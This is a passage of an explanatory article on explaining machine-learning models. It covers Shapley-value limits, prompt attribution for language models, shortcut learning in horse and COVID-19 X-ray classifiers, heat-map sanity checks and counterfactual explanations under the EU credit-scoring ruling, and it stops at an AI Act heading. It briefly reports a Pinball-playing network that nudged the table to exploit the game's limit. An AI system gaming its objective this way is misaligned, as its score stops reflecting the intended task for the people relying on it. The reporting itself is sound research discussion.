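If a model's only feature is income, an applicant's SHAP value is the model's score for that applicant minus the average score. When both scores are 0.5, the SHAP value is zero, whether the score is rising steeply, falling steeply or flat near the applicant's income. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that treated Shapley values close to zero as a sign that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on the results. According to the theorem, that conclusion does not follow from the values alone.

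The theorem does not cover linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. It also does not apply to simple gradients, which reliably identify the effect of a small enough change. The theorem concerns the worst case over many possible models, so real models might be easier to explain.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether explanation methods could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise a model's output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They used small neural networks on five tables of data and three sets of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images. The image result has little bearing on the wolf experiment, though, because the features were single pixels, and changing one pixel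 matters much less than hiding all the snow.

They propose defining the question first and then querying the model directly. To find out whether an output depends on a feature, you can try many values of the feature and see whether the output changes. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a certain level of sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. In the two-part wolf example, four queries are enough. The table of scores shows that hiding the snow lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.40, which is more informative than the attribution of 0.525.

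### Replies and repairs

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that people sometimes want to divide up a total. *Shapley in Context* (2026) considers language models that read financial text and produce a measure of risk. A risk manager may want to know how much of the total comes from each part of the text, and Shapley values with a fixed baseline provide shares that add up. The paper shows that they also follow several rules that fit financial intuition, but lists the amount of computation they require as a notable limitation. This is a good reason to use Shapley values for dividing up risk, but not for working out how the risk would change if the text were different.

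*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that Bilodeau and colleagues offered no clear way forward. Its theorems are in one respect more pessimistic, since they show that giving each feature a separate attribution score can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. But they also show that scoring groups of features can succeed where scoring single features fails. In the wolf photographs, that would mean giving one score to snow and pale sky if the model responds to the combination.

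*VARSHAP* (2025) proposes another repair. It criticises SHAP for depending on how a model behaves on inputs far from the case being explained, and offers a more local version. This addresses one of the two causes that Bilodeau and colleagues identify for their result. The other is the requirement that attributions add up to a total.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) shows that exact Shapley values can violate a condition for handling redundant features, and that SHAP meets three other conditions for reliability only under restrictive assumptions, such as that the model is smooth. Many popular models made of decision trees are not smooth, because their output jumps when a feature crosses a threshold.

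### Attributions for language models

Researchers now use the same methods to find which parts of a prompt led to a language model's answer. *ContextCite* (2024) adapts LIME's approach to the documents and other text a model receives. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes the procedure, in which the investigator removes random sets of passages, measures the probability p that the model would still write the same answer, and fits a linear model to log(p / (1 − p)). A model often uses only a few passages for a given answer, so the number of trials can be smaller than the number of passages. ContextCite's uses include checking whether a source supports a statement and detecting passages that an attacker has planted.

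Removing random sets of instructions also handles overlap between them better than the one-at-a-time deletions described for Grok. Suppose either of two instructions is enough to raise the rate of hateful replies from 0 to 30%, and having both has no further effect. Deleting either one alone changes nothing, but each has a Shapley value of 15 percentage points, the average of the 30 points it adds when it comes first and the zero it adds when it comes second.

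Shapley values can still hide how words work together. A model that scores how positive a film review is might give 0.50 to a review with the words "not" and "bad" removed, 0.40 with only "not", 0.10 with only "bad" and 0.70 with "not bad". Adding "bad" lowers the score by 0.40 when "not" is absent and raises it by 0.30 when "not" is present. Shapley values average such effects, giving 0.25 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad", so "bad" looks almost irrelevant.

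*SPEX* (2025) looks for such interactions directly. Earlier methods handled only about 20 parts of an input, while SPEX handles about 1,000 by assuming that few of the possible interactions matter. It reproduced language models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each part alone. Because it needs only a model's outputs, it works on closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, but it takes tens of thousands of queries. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) reports a version that needs about a tenth as many, based on the observation that when several words interact, smaller groups of the same words usually do too.

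Some shortcuts reduce computation by explaining a substitute model instead of the original. *TokenShapley* (2025) calculates exact Shapley values for single tokens, but for a simpler model that compares each token with its nearest neighbours in the context. How well these values explain the language model depends on how closely the two models match.

Models that answer questions about pictures can have a problem similar to the wolf classifier's. They can often guess the answer from the question alone, for instance by replying "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) measures this with Shapley values, treating the pieces of the question and the picture as players and dividing the credit for the answer among them. The method has to estimate these values because there are thousands of pieces, too many for an exact calculation. If nearly all the credit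 goes to the question, the model has probably ignored the picture, even if its answer is correct.

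## Image models that read tags and hospital markings, and the use of heat maps

Researchers chose the wolf classifier's training photographs so that it would rely on snow, but image models also pick up such cues by accident. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) described a classifier that recognised many horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Researchers at the University of Washington later found that models for detecting COVID-19 relied on lettering in chest X-rays. Both groups found these cues with heat maps, which colour an image by how much each part contributed to the output. They then edited images to check what the heat maps suggested.

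### The horse tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that works from statistics about small patches of a picture. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both models scored well on the test photographs, including those of horses.

For horse photographs, the network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were brightest in the lower left corner, where some photographs had a tag naming their source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag, and nobody had noticed that the tags were typical of horse pictures. The test photographs came from the same collection, so relying on the tag improved the classifier's score.

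When the researchers cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier became much less confident, but the network's output hardly changed. They also pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, and the classifier's answer changed from car to horse. The Ferrari test is more convincing because cutting out a tag might confuse a model simply by damaging the picture, but damage would not explain why adding a tag made the classifier answer "horse".

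Researchers call this kind of behaviour Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to understand human language and do arithmetic. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* explains that Hans was responding to his questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see their faces.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found another odd strategy in a neural network that played the Atari game Pinball better than people do. After long training, its heat maps highlighted a few high-scoring switches but not the flippers. The network had learned to move the ball near a switch and nudge the table so that the ball rolled over the switch again and again. A real pinball machine would have ended the turn after a few such nudges, but they stayed below the video game's limit.

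### Sorting thousands of heat maps

Looking through heat maps one by one is slow, and a person may miss a cue that appears in only some of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts heat maps into groups:

1. Make a heat map for every photograph of one class, such as horses.
2. Shrink the heat maps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar they are to one another, and group them with a standard method called spectral clustering.
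4. Estimate how many distinct groups there are.
5. Look at some examples from each group.

Spectral clustering treats the heat maps as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar ones. It then uses the links to calculate a list of numbers called eigenvalues. If the heat maps formed four completely separate groups, the first four eigenvalues would be zero and the fifth would be larger. Real groups overlap, so the investigator looks for a large jump between one eigenvalue and the next.

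SpRAy found that the Fisher vector classifier recognised horses in four ways. One group of heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The remaining two groups highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

SpRAy also revealed a flaw in the neural network, which had seemed the sounder of the two models. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of non-square photographs. In aeroplane photographs this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had already manually checked heat maps for all 20 classes and missed this. When they changed the padding, the network's output changed considerably.

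The method groups heat maps by where they are bright, so a tag that always sits in the same corner produces a clear group. A cue that could be anywhere in the picture, or that affects the whole picture, such as a slight blur, would be much harder to find.

### COVID-19 models and the hospitals behind the X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported that their models could detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt typical models of this kind and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. They used two datasets, each of which combined two collections:

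| | X-rays with COVID-19 | X-rays without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408, from scientific papers and websites | 112,120, from one American hospital |
| Dataset II | 1,596, from several hospitals around Valencia, Spain | 96,270, from one hospital in Valencia |

Dataset I resembles the data the published models used. All its positive X-rays come from one collection and all its negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the collections perfectly separates positive patients from negative ones. A model can score well by recognising where an X-ray came from, without learning anything about the disease. Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" in an article by the university's Allen School (2021).

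Models trained on Dataset I did very well on new X-rays from that dataset, but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. Models trained on Dataset II also did well on test images from their own dataset and badly on Dataset I. DeGrave and colleagues had expected training on Dataset II to work better, because its X-rays came from a single region.

The researchers considered other explanations. Large networks might be more likely to learn such cues, but simpler models had the same problem. The X-rays from scientific papers might also show more obvious signs of disease than those from Valencia, where some patients had tested positive without visible signs in their lungs. The researchers therefore counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19, but performance still dropped.

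An older study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, suggests how much a model can gain from recognising the hospital. Its network was trained on X-rays from two hospital systems, one of which had much more pneumonia than the other. The network's AUC, the measure used earlier for the Pittsburgh models, was 0.931 on test images from those systems and 0.815 on images from a third. A trivial model that ranked patients only by how common pneumonia was at their hospital scored 0.861 on the images from the first two systems.

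### What the COVID-19 models had learned

The heat maps for the COVID-19 models sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, along with arrows, the corners of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely use any of these other features to assess COVID-19, but the lettering and the patients' position differed between the collections.

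DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative network to make COVID-negative X-rays look positive, and the reverse. The network changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also changed the lettering and the brightness of the edges. The COVID-19 models usually gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis, so they must have used some of the features the network had changed, though this result alone does not identify which.

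To test the lettering separately, the researchers swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive X-ray and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, a rise that multiplies the odds by about a million. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these had as large an effect on the positive X-ray, and only four did on the negative one. In a similar test, they moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they usually appeared in positive ones, and the predicted odds rose about 700-fold.

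These very large effects establish that the models used the markers, which the heat maps could only suggest. Because the effects come from individual images, they do not show how often a marker determined the diagnosis.

Tests at a new hospital can also fail to reveal that a model relies on such cues. DeGrave and colleagues found that, in both datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray passed through the body from front to back or back to front. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model that has learned to recognise men will predict the disease better than chance at both. The researchers therefore concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease.

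DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of these models was probably rare or nonexistent, since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but possibly only for research.

Janizek said in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that changing a model's architecture had a limited effect, while collecting better data had a very large one. He and DeGrave recommended that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative X-rays. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* supports the emphasis on data. It describes networks trained to detect differences in sharpness or contrast between positive and negative X-rays. The networks detected both differences in COVIDx, an early public dataset from computer scientists, but neither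 in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

DeGrave and colleagues took the positive X-rays in Dataset II from one of those three. The cues in that dataset probably arose when they combined these images with negative X-rays from elsewhere, although a model could exploit many differences besides sharpness and contrast.

### How the heat maps work

Unlike LIME and Kernel SHAP, the methods below use the network's internal calculations, so they need access to the model but take much less computation.

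The simplest is the plain gradient. If S(x) is the model's score for "horse" and x is the image, the heat map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

A pixel is bright if a tiny change to it would change the score a lot. This can miss a feature that has already had its full effect. Take a model with a single input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, because changing x slightly would not change the output. Yet the output is 1 at x = 2, compared with 0 at a baseline of x = 0. Similarly, a horse tag might be so conspicuous that making it slightly fainter would not affect the classifier's score.

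Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along the way from a baseline x̄ to the actual input:

IG(x) = (x − x̄) · ∫₀¹ f′(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

In the example, x̄ is 0 and x is 2, so the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by x − x̄ = 2 gives 1, the full rise in the output. Both results are correct, since the gradient at x measures the effect of a small change to x, which is zero here, and integrated gradients measures how much the output has changed from the baseline.

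Integrated gradients would also give 0 with a baseline of 1, since the output is the same at 1 and 2. The usual baseline for photographs is a black image, so black pixels always get an attribution of zero, even if the model relies on a black tag. DeGrave and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over many baselines taken from the negative X-rays in the training data. They got similar heat maps when they took the baselines from the other dataset instead.

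Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, is the method that Lapuschkin and colleagues used. It starts with the model's score and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. The rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) · Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the share that neuron j has received, and zᵢⱼ is how much neuron i in the layer before contributed to it. Suppose the score for "horse" is 10, of which 8 came from neuron A and 2 from neuron B. If three quarters of A's input came from the tag and a quarter from the horse, and all of B's came from the horse, the tag gets 6 and the horse gets 2 + 2 = 4. The total remains 10. In practice, researchers use several versions of the rule for different layers, and the choice affects the heat map.

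Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of an image network. A convolutional layer scans the picture for many small patterns and produces a grid for each, showing where the pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ and heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

where Aᵏ is the grid for pattern k and Z is the number of cells in it. The weight αₖ is the average effect of that pattern on the score. Suppose lettering has a weight of 0.5 and grass has a weight of −0.2. A corner with activations of 4 for lettering and 1 for grass gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, so it is bright. A patch of lawn with activations of 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which Grad-CAM sets to zero. The grids are much coarser than the photograph, so the result can show that a corner mattered but not which letters in it.

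### Heat maps of random networks

A convincing heat map may highlight a horse simply because the horse has clear outlines. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests for this. In the first, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. In the second, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels, so it could only memorise the answers. If a heat map explains what a network has learned, it should change a great deal in both tests.

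The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed. This variant of the gradient discards negative values on the way back through the network and produces sharper pictures. Its heat maps hardly changed after the researchers randomised the parameters, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without a trained model.

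In heat maps of a bird made with integrated gradients, the outline remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the attributions had changed sign so often that their correlation with the originals was close to zero. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, traced the outline to the method's multiplication by the input, which copies the structure of the image into the heat map regardless of the model's parameters. They also found that conclusions from images did not transfer directly to text.

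Some researchers responded by repairing the methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares the gradients for all possible labels, not just the chosen one, and removes pixels that appear irrelevant to the choice. With this change, LRP and a method that multiplies the gradient by the input both pass the sanity checks.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the tests because many of the images contain a single object in the middle. A random network may respond to that object because there is nothing else to respond to, and a trained network should respond to it too, so their heat maps can be similar even if the method works. They built tasks in which the heat maps should differ. In one, each image showed two things side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided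 backpropagation highlighted both for a random network, but only the espresso for the trained one.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with how the tests compare heat maps. A common measure of visual similarity, SSIM, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are how much the two heat maps vary, σ_AB is how much they vary together, and C is a small constant. For two heat maps of unrelated random noise, σ_AB is zero and the whole factor is close to zero. The test then counts the heat maps as very different, which is a good result, so a method that drew random dots would pass easily. The plain gradient produces noisy heat maps, which may be part of the reason it did so well.

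Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heat map should stay partly the same when only the later layers are random. If the early layers do not respond to a patch of grass, later layers cannot use it, so the grass should remain dark on the map. When the researchers covered parts of images to see which mattered to the output, guided backpropagation and LRP predicted the effects better than the plain gradient or integrated gradients.

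This argument explains why a heat map might change only a little after someone randomises a few layers. It does not explain why guided backpropagation still produced nearly the same picture for an entirely random network, although Yona and Greenfeld's objection might. It is most reasonable to treat failing the test as a reason to investigate a method further, and passing it as only weak evidence that the heat maps are right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting at least one of the original checks together with separate measures of faithfulness and stability. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses randomisation as one of several tests and acknowledges the objections.

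Tests that cover or delete pixels can also mislead. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes a benchmark in which researchers removed the pixels that a heat map ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much worse it became. Several heat-map methods did about as well as a random ranking. Later work found that filling the gaps with a fixed colour can distort the result, and that the size of the removed patches also affects it. The evidence about the horse tag and the X-ray markers avoids most of these problems, because the researchers changed something recognisable and saw the label or diagnosis change.

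### Looking for a cue that nobody suspects

An investigator has to notice a tag before testing its effect by pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help investigators notice such cues. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In some of the training data, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to every image of one class. They counted a model as flawed if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if it moved less than 10%.

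The heat maps usually highlighted a visible tag when the model relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the model did not. The table shows how closely heat maps of tagged dog photographs matched an ideal heat map that highlighted only the tag, measured by SSIM, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Model that relied on the tag | Model that ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
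| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients for several noisy copies of an image. With the plain gradient, the sound model looked slightly more suspicious than the flawed one. The gap was larger for the hand X-rays, where the plain gradient scored 0.65 for the flawed model and 0.56 for the sound one, but someone looking at only one heat map could still easily mistake a sound model for a flawed one. No method reliably revealed the blurred background.

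Adebayo and colleagues also compared heat maps from the flawed and sound models on images without the cue, which may be the only images an investigator has. They concluded that the heat maps did not reveal the flaw. The figures are hard to interpret because, for most methods, the two sets of heat maps were only weakly similar, so there was some difference to see. But an investigator would normally have no sound model for comparison, so they would not know that the difference meant anything.

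The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. They warned some participants about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
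|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people somewhat more doubtful about the flawed model, but not enough to reject it. They rejected it only when they had both a warning and TCAV scores. This makes sense because TCAV's users have to choose a concept to test.

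*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the cue is unknown, and argues more optimistically that some may be effective. The horse tag example also shows that heat maps can reveal a cue nobody was looking for. The tag was easier to find because it was visible, always in a similar place, and present in many of the photographs the researchers examined. Heat maps of untagged photographs would not have revealed it.

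### Heat maps beside a doctor's diagnosis

A doctor who uses a diagnostic model has even less opportunity to investigate. In a 2023 randomised study, Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians advice from deliberately biased AI models, with or without heat maps. *An Exploratory Study*, a 2026 paper on AI and medical images, reports that the clinicians' accuracy fell significantly when the AI was biased against, for example, elderly or obese patients. The clinicians evidently did not reliably recognise and ignore bad advice.

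Heat maps may add little even when the AI's advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding SmoothGrad heat maps raised this to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. The surgeons saw the three versions in sequence, so practice might account for some of the gains.

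The same review reports a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for trust and ease of understanding. These ratings measure how plausible the heat maps seem. A doctor who trusts a diagnosis more because the heat map highlights the lungs could be making a mistake, since it can highlight the lungs whether the diagnosis is right or wrong.

### The same flaw in newer models

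Larger models and more data have not removed the problem. *An Exploratory Study* cites evidence that language models that can read medical images also use features unrelated to the diagnosis. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, published in 2025, notes that models of various designs learn from text annotations and patients' positions, for COVID-19 and other diseases, and that adding data does not necessarily help. It introduces AutoQC, a free program that checks collections of X-rays before training and flags images for a person to review.

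Such checks work best for cues that someone has thought of. *Mask of Truth*, also from 2025, points out that most methods for detecting these biases look for a single type and need prior knowledge of it, although each new dataset may contain different ones. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that heat maps from larger image models were not consistently better at highlighting the right part of the picture.

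## A refused phone contract and explanations of what would have to change

A customer whom a company has turned down cannot run its model repeatedly to test it, as researchers usually can, and she may mainly want to know what would have got her accepted. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check found her not creditworthy. Her attempt to find out why led to a ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU in February 2025.

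### A good score and a refusal

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU calls the customer CK. The credit check came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells such assessments. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic behind its assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

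The company had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company should have explained more, or at least properly justified its refusal to do so. The company provided nothing further, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK challenged the city's decision in court.

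The Vienna court that heard this second case noticed that CK's credit standing was very good according to the information she had received, including the score, yet the operator had refused her because of the same company's assessment. The explanation was apparently unfaithful, and nobody has publicly established whether the refusal itself was a mistake.

The court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed

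- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex,
- the mathematical formula,
- the value the company had given her for each factor, and
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

So that she could check all this, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

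These items suggest a fairly simple points system rather than a neural network. If so, CK could not understand her score because the company kept the system secret, so a readable model would not have helped her.

### What the court required

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing. This rule still applied to Dun & Bradstreet even though the operator made the final decision about CK. In a 2023 case about the German company SCHUFA, the court had held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

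The Court of Justice held that customers like CK have a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. An account that merely sounds right would not meet this standard. If Dun & Bradstreet had given CK one result and the operator another, it would also have to explain the difference.

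A company can't meet the requirement by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also can't refuse to explain on the grounds that the calculation is complicated. The court suggested that telling a customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result could be enough.

This is easier to understand than the expert's list but harder to check, because a customer who has only a short explanation must trust that it matches the formula. The court ruled that a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A judge can therefore have the explanation checked against a formula that the customer never sees. The court also ruled that an Austrian law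 that generally denied customers access if it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

The Court of Justice of the EU interprets EU law but does not settle the dispute itself, as it notes in its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). CK's case therefore went back to Vienna, more than five years after she first won. The interpretation also binds other courts in the EU that face the same question.

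### Searching for the smallest change

The kind of explanation that the court suggested was already known as a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that companies tell people the smallest change to their data that would have changed the decision. They considered three purposes for such an explanation: understanding a decision, contesting it and getting a different one in future.

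Suppose a lender calculates

score = 0.04 × income − 0.10 × debt

with both amounts in thousands of euros, and accepts applicants who score at least 1.0. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 5 scores 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, so the lender refuses. The score is 0.3 too low. Raising income by 0.3 / 0.04 = 7.5 would have closed the gap, and so would cutting debt by 0.3 / 0.10 = 3. The lender could tell the applicant, "You would have been accepted with an income of 37,500 euros, or with a debt of 2,000 euros."

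The applicant can use these figures without seeing the formula. Shapley values would only divide up the difference between this applicant's score and an average one, so the applicant wouldn't learn from them how much has to change.

With a more complicated model, a computer has to search for the answer. Wachter and colleagues express the search as

argmin over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

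where x is the applicant's actual data, x′ is the altered data, f is the model and y′ is the score needed. The first term penalises altered data that miss the required score, and d measures how far they are from the original. In practice, the search starts with a small λ, which keeps x′ close to x, and increases λ until the score is close enough to y′. The procedure can follow gradients as training does, but it adjusts the input and leaves the model's parameters alone.

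Researchers use almost the same search to create adversarial examples, such as photographs altered too slightly for people to see but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Such a change would not help someone understand the decision, so the measure of distance has to favour changes that mean something to people.

### Choosing the distance

Adding up the euros is one option, but 1,000 euros of income and 1,000 euros of debt may not be equally easy to change, and a model may also use features that are not in euros, such as years at an address. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that feature typically varies:

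d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k. For income, it is the median of the distances between each person's income and the median income in the data. A change then counts as small if it is small compared with the ordinary differences between people.

The choice of distance measure can change the advice completely. The last row of this table uses invented median absolute deviations of 10,000 euros for income and 2,000 euros for debt.

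| How the lender measures distance | Income needed | Debt needed |
|---|---|---|
| Total euros changed | 30,000 | 2,000 |
| Straight-line distance | about 31,030 | about 2,410 |
| Changes divided by median absolute deviation | 37,500 | 5,000 |

Straight-line distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Minimizing it tends to spread the change over many features, which would make the explanation long and confusing if the model had 50 features. Minimizing the sum of absolute changes tends to alter only a few.

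The search also needs limits. A lender might hold the applicant's place of birth fixed, allow age only to increase and stop debt from falling below zero. A second applicant, with an income of 20 and a debt of 2, scores 0.6. Paying off the whole debt would raise this score to only 0.8, so the search also has to raise income to at least 25. If the lender had ruled out pay rises of more than 20%, the search would find no answer. That is worth telling the applicant too, because it means no realistic change would have been enough.

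### Many right answers

Every combination of income and debt that scores exactly 1.0 is a true answer to the first applicant's question. An income of 35,000 euros and a debt of 4,000 would also have worked. The three distances in the table are all defensible, and the lender's formula gives no reason to prefer one.

The company can choose which counterfactual to give, so it has some control over what the applicant learns. Even a counterfactual that is faithful to the model can leave out what the applicant most needs to know. If the model used both income and postcode, for example, the company could truthfully tell every rejected applicant that a higher income would have changed the decision, without mentioning that some of them would have been accepted at another address.

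Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals instead of one. A lender could also let applicants choose which features to vary, since they know better than the lender whether they could pay off a loan or find a better job. Or a regulator could fix the distance in advance. This would stop a lender from choosing the most convenient answer for each applicant, though the choice still wouldn't be neutral.

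More answers also reveal more of the formula. From the two answers in the example, an applicant can work out that 7,500 euros of income counts as much as 3,000 euros of debt, so the lender gives each euro of debt 2.5 times the weight of a euro of income. Applicants who shared their answers could reconstruct much of a simple model, and a company like Dun & Bradstreet might object that this would reveal trade secrets. Under the 2025 ruling, it would have to take that objection to an authority or a court.

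### Advice that fails

A counterfactual can be accurate but impossible to act on. The expert gave CK's date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data behind her score. If a score depended mainly on such things, a true explanation might be that she would have got the contract had she been ten years older. She couldn't change her age, but she might well want to contest the decision. Limiting the search for counterfactuals to things people can change would produce more practical advice but hide reasons like this. A company should therefore search twice, with that limit for people who want advice and without it for people who want to challenge the decision.

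Changing one feature can also change another. Suppose the lender's score also included 0.05 for every thousand euros of savings. If the first applicant again started at 0.7 and followed the advice by using 3,000 euros of savings to pay off debt, the score would rise by 0.30 and fall by 0.15, reaching only 0.85. The statement about the original decision was correct because it assumed that everything else stayed the same, but it was bad advice for someone paying off debt with savings. To give better advice, the lender would need information that the scoring model does not contain about how the features affect one another in the applicant's life.

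Retraining can also invalidate a counterfactual. Suppose the lender updates the model a year later and the weight for debt rises from 0.10 to 0.12. An applicant who had raised their income to 37,500 euros would now score 0.90, and one who had cut their debt to 2,000 euros would score 0.96, so the lender would refuse both. Counterfactuals are especially vulnerable to retraining because the search looks for the smallest sufficient change and stops as soon as the score reaches 1.0, which leaves no margin if the model changes.

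The lender could base its advice on a higher score. With a target of 1.2, it would have told the applicant to raise income to 42,500 euros or pay off the whole debt, and either would still have been enough after the update. But the applicant would have had to earn another 5,000 euros or pay off another 2,000 euros of debt, which might have been unnecessary if the model had stayed the same. It might be fairer for the lender to honour its advice for a fixed period, since the lender decides when to retrain the model.

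The counterfactual can still correctly explain the original refusal. Companies could avoid some disappointment by distinguishing what would have changed that decision from what they expect to accept next time.

### Whether the rule is fair

An applicant who learns that a debt of 2,000 euros would have been low enough still does not know whether the lender had good reason to give debt so much weight. For the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk, a counterfactual might have correctly shown that a patient would have been rated as higher risk without asthma, but a doctor would still have needed to know about intensive care to see what was wrong.

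Counterfactuals can still expose some unfair rules. Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, entrance exam score and earlier grades. Some of the counterfactuals for Black students changed the student's race, which showed that the predictions depended on it.

Even if a counterfactual changes only income, race may still affect the model's decisions, either directly or through a feature such as postcode. To find out, an investigator has to compare decisions across groups of applicants, which an individual customer cannot do, however good her own explanation is.

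### Article 86 of the AI Act

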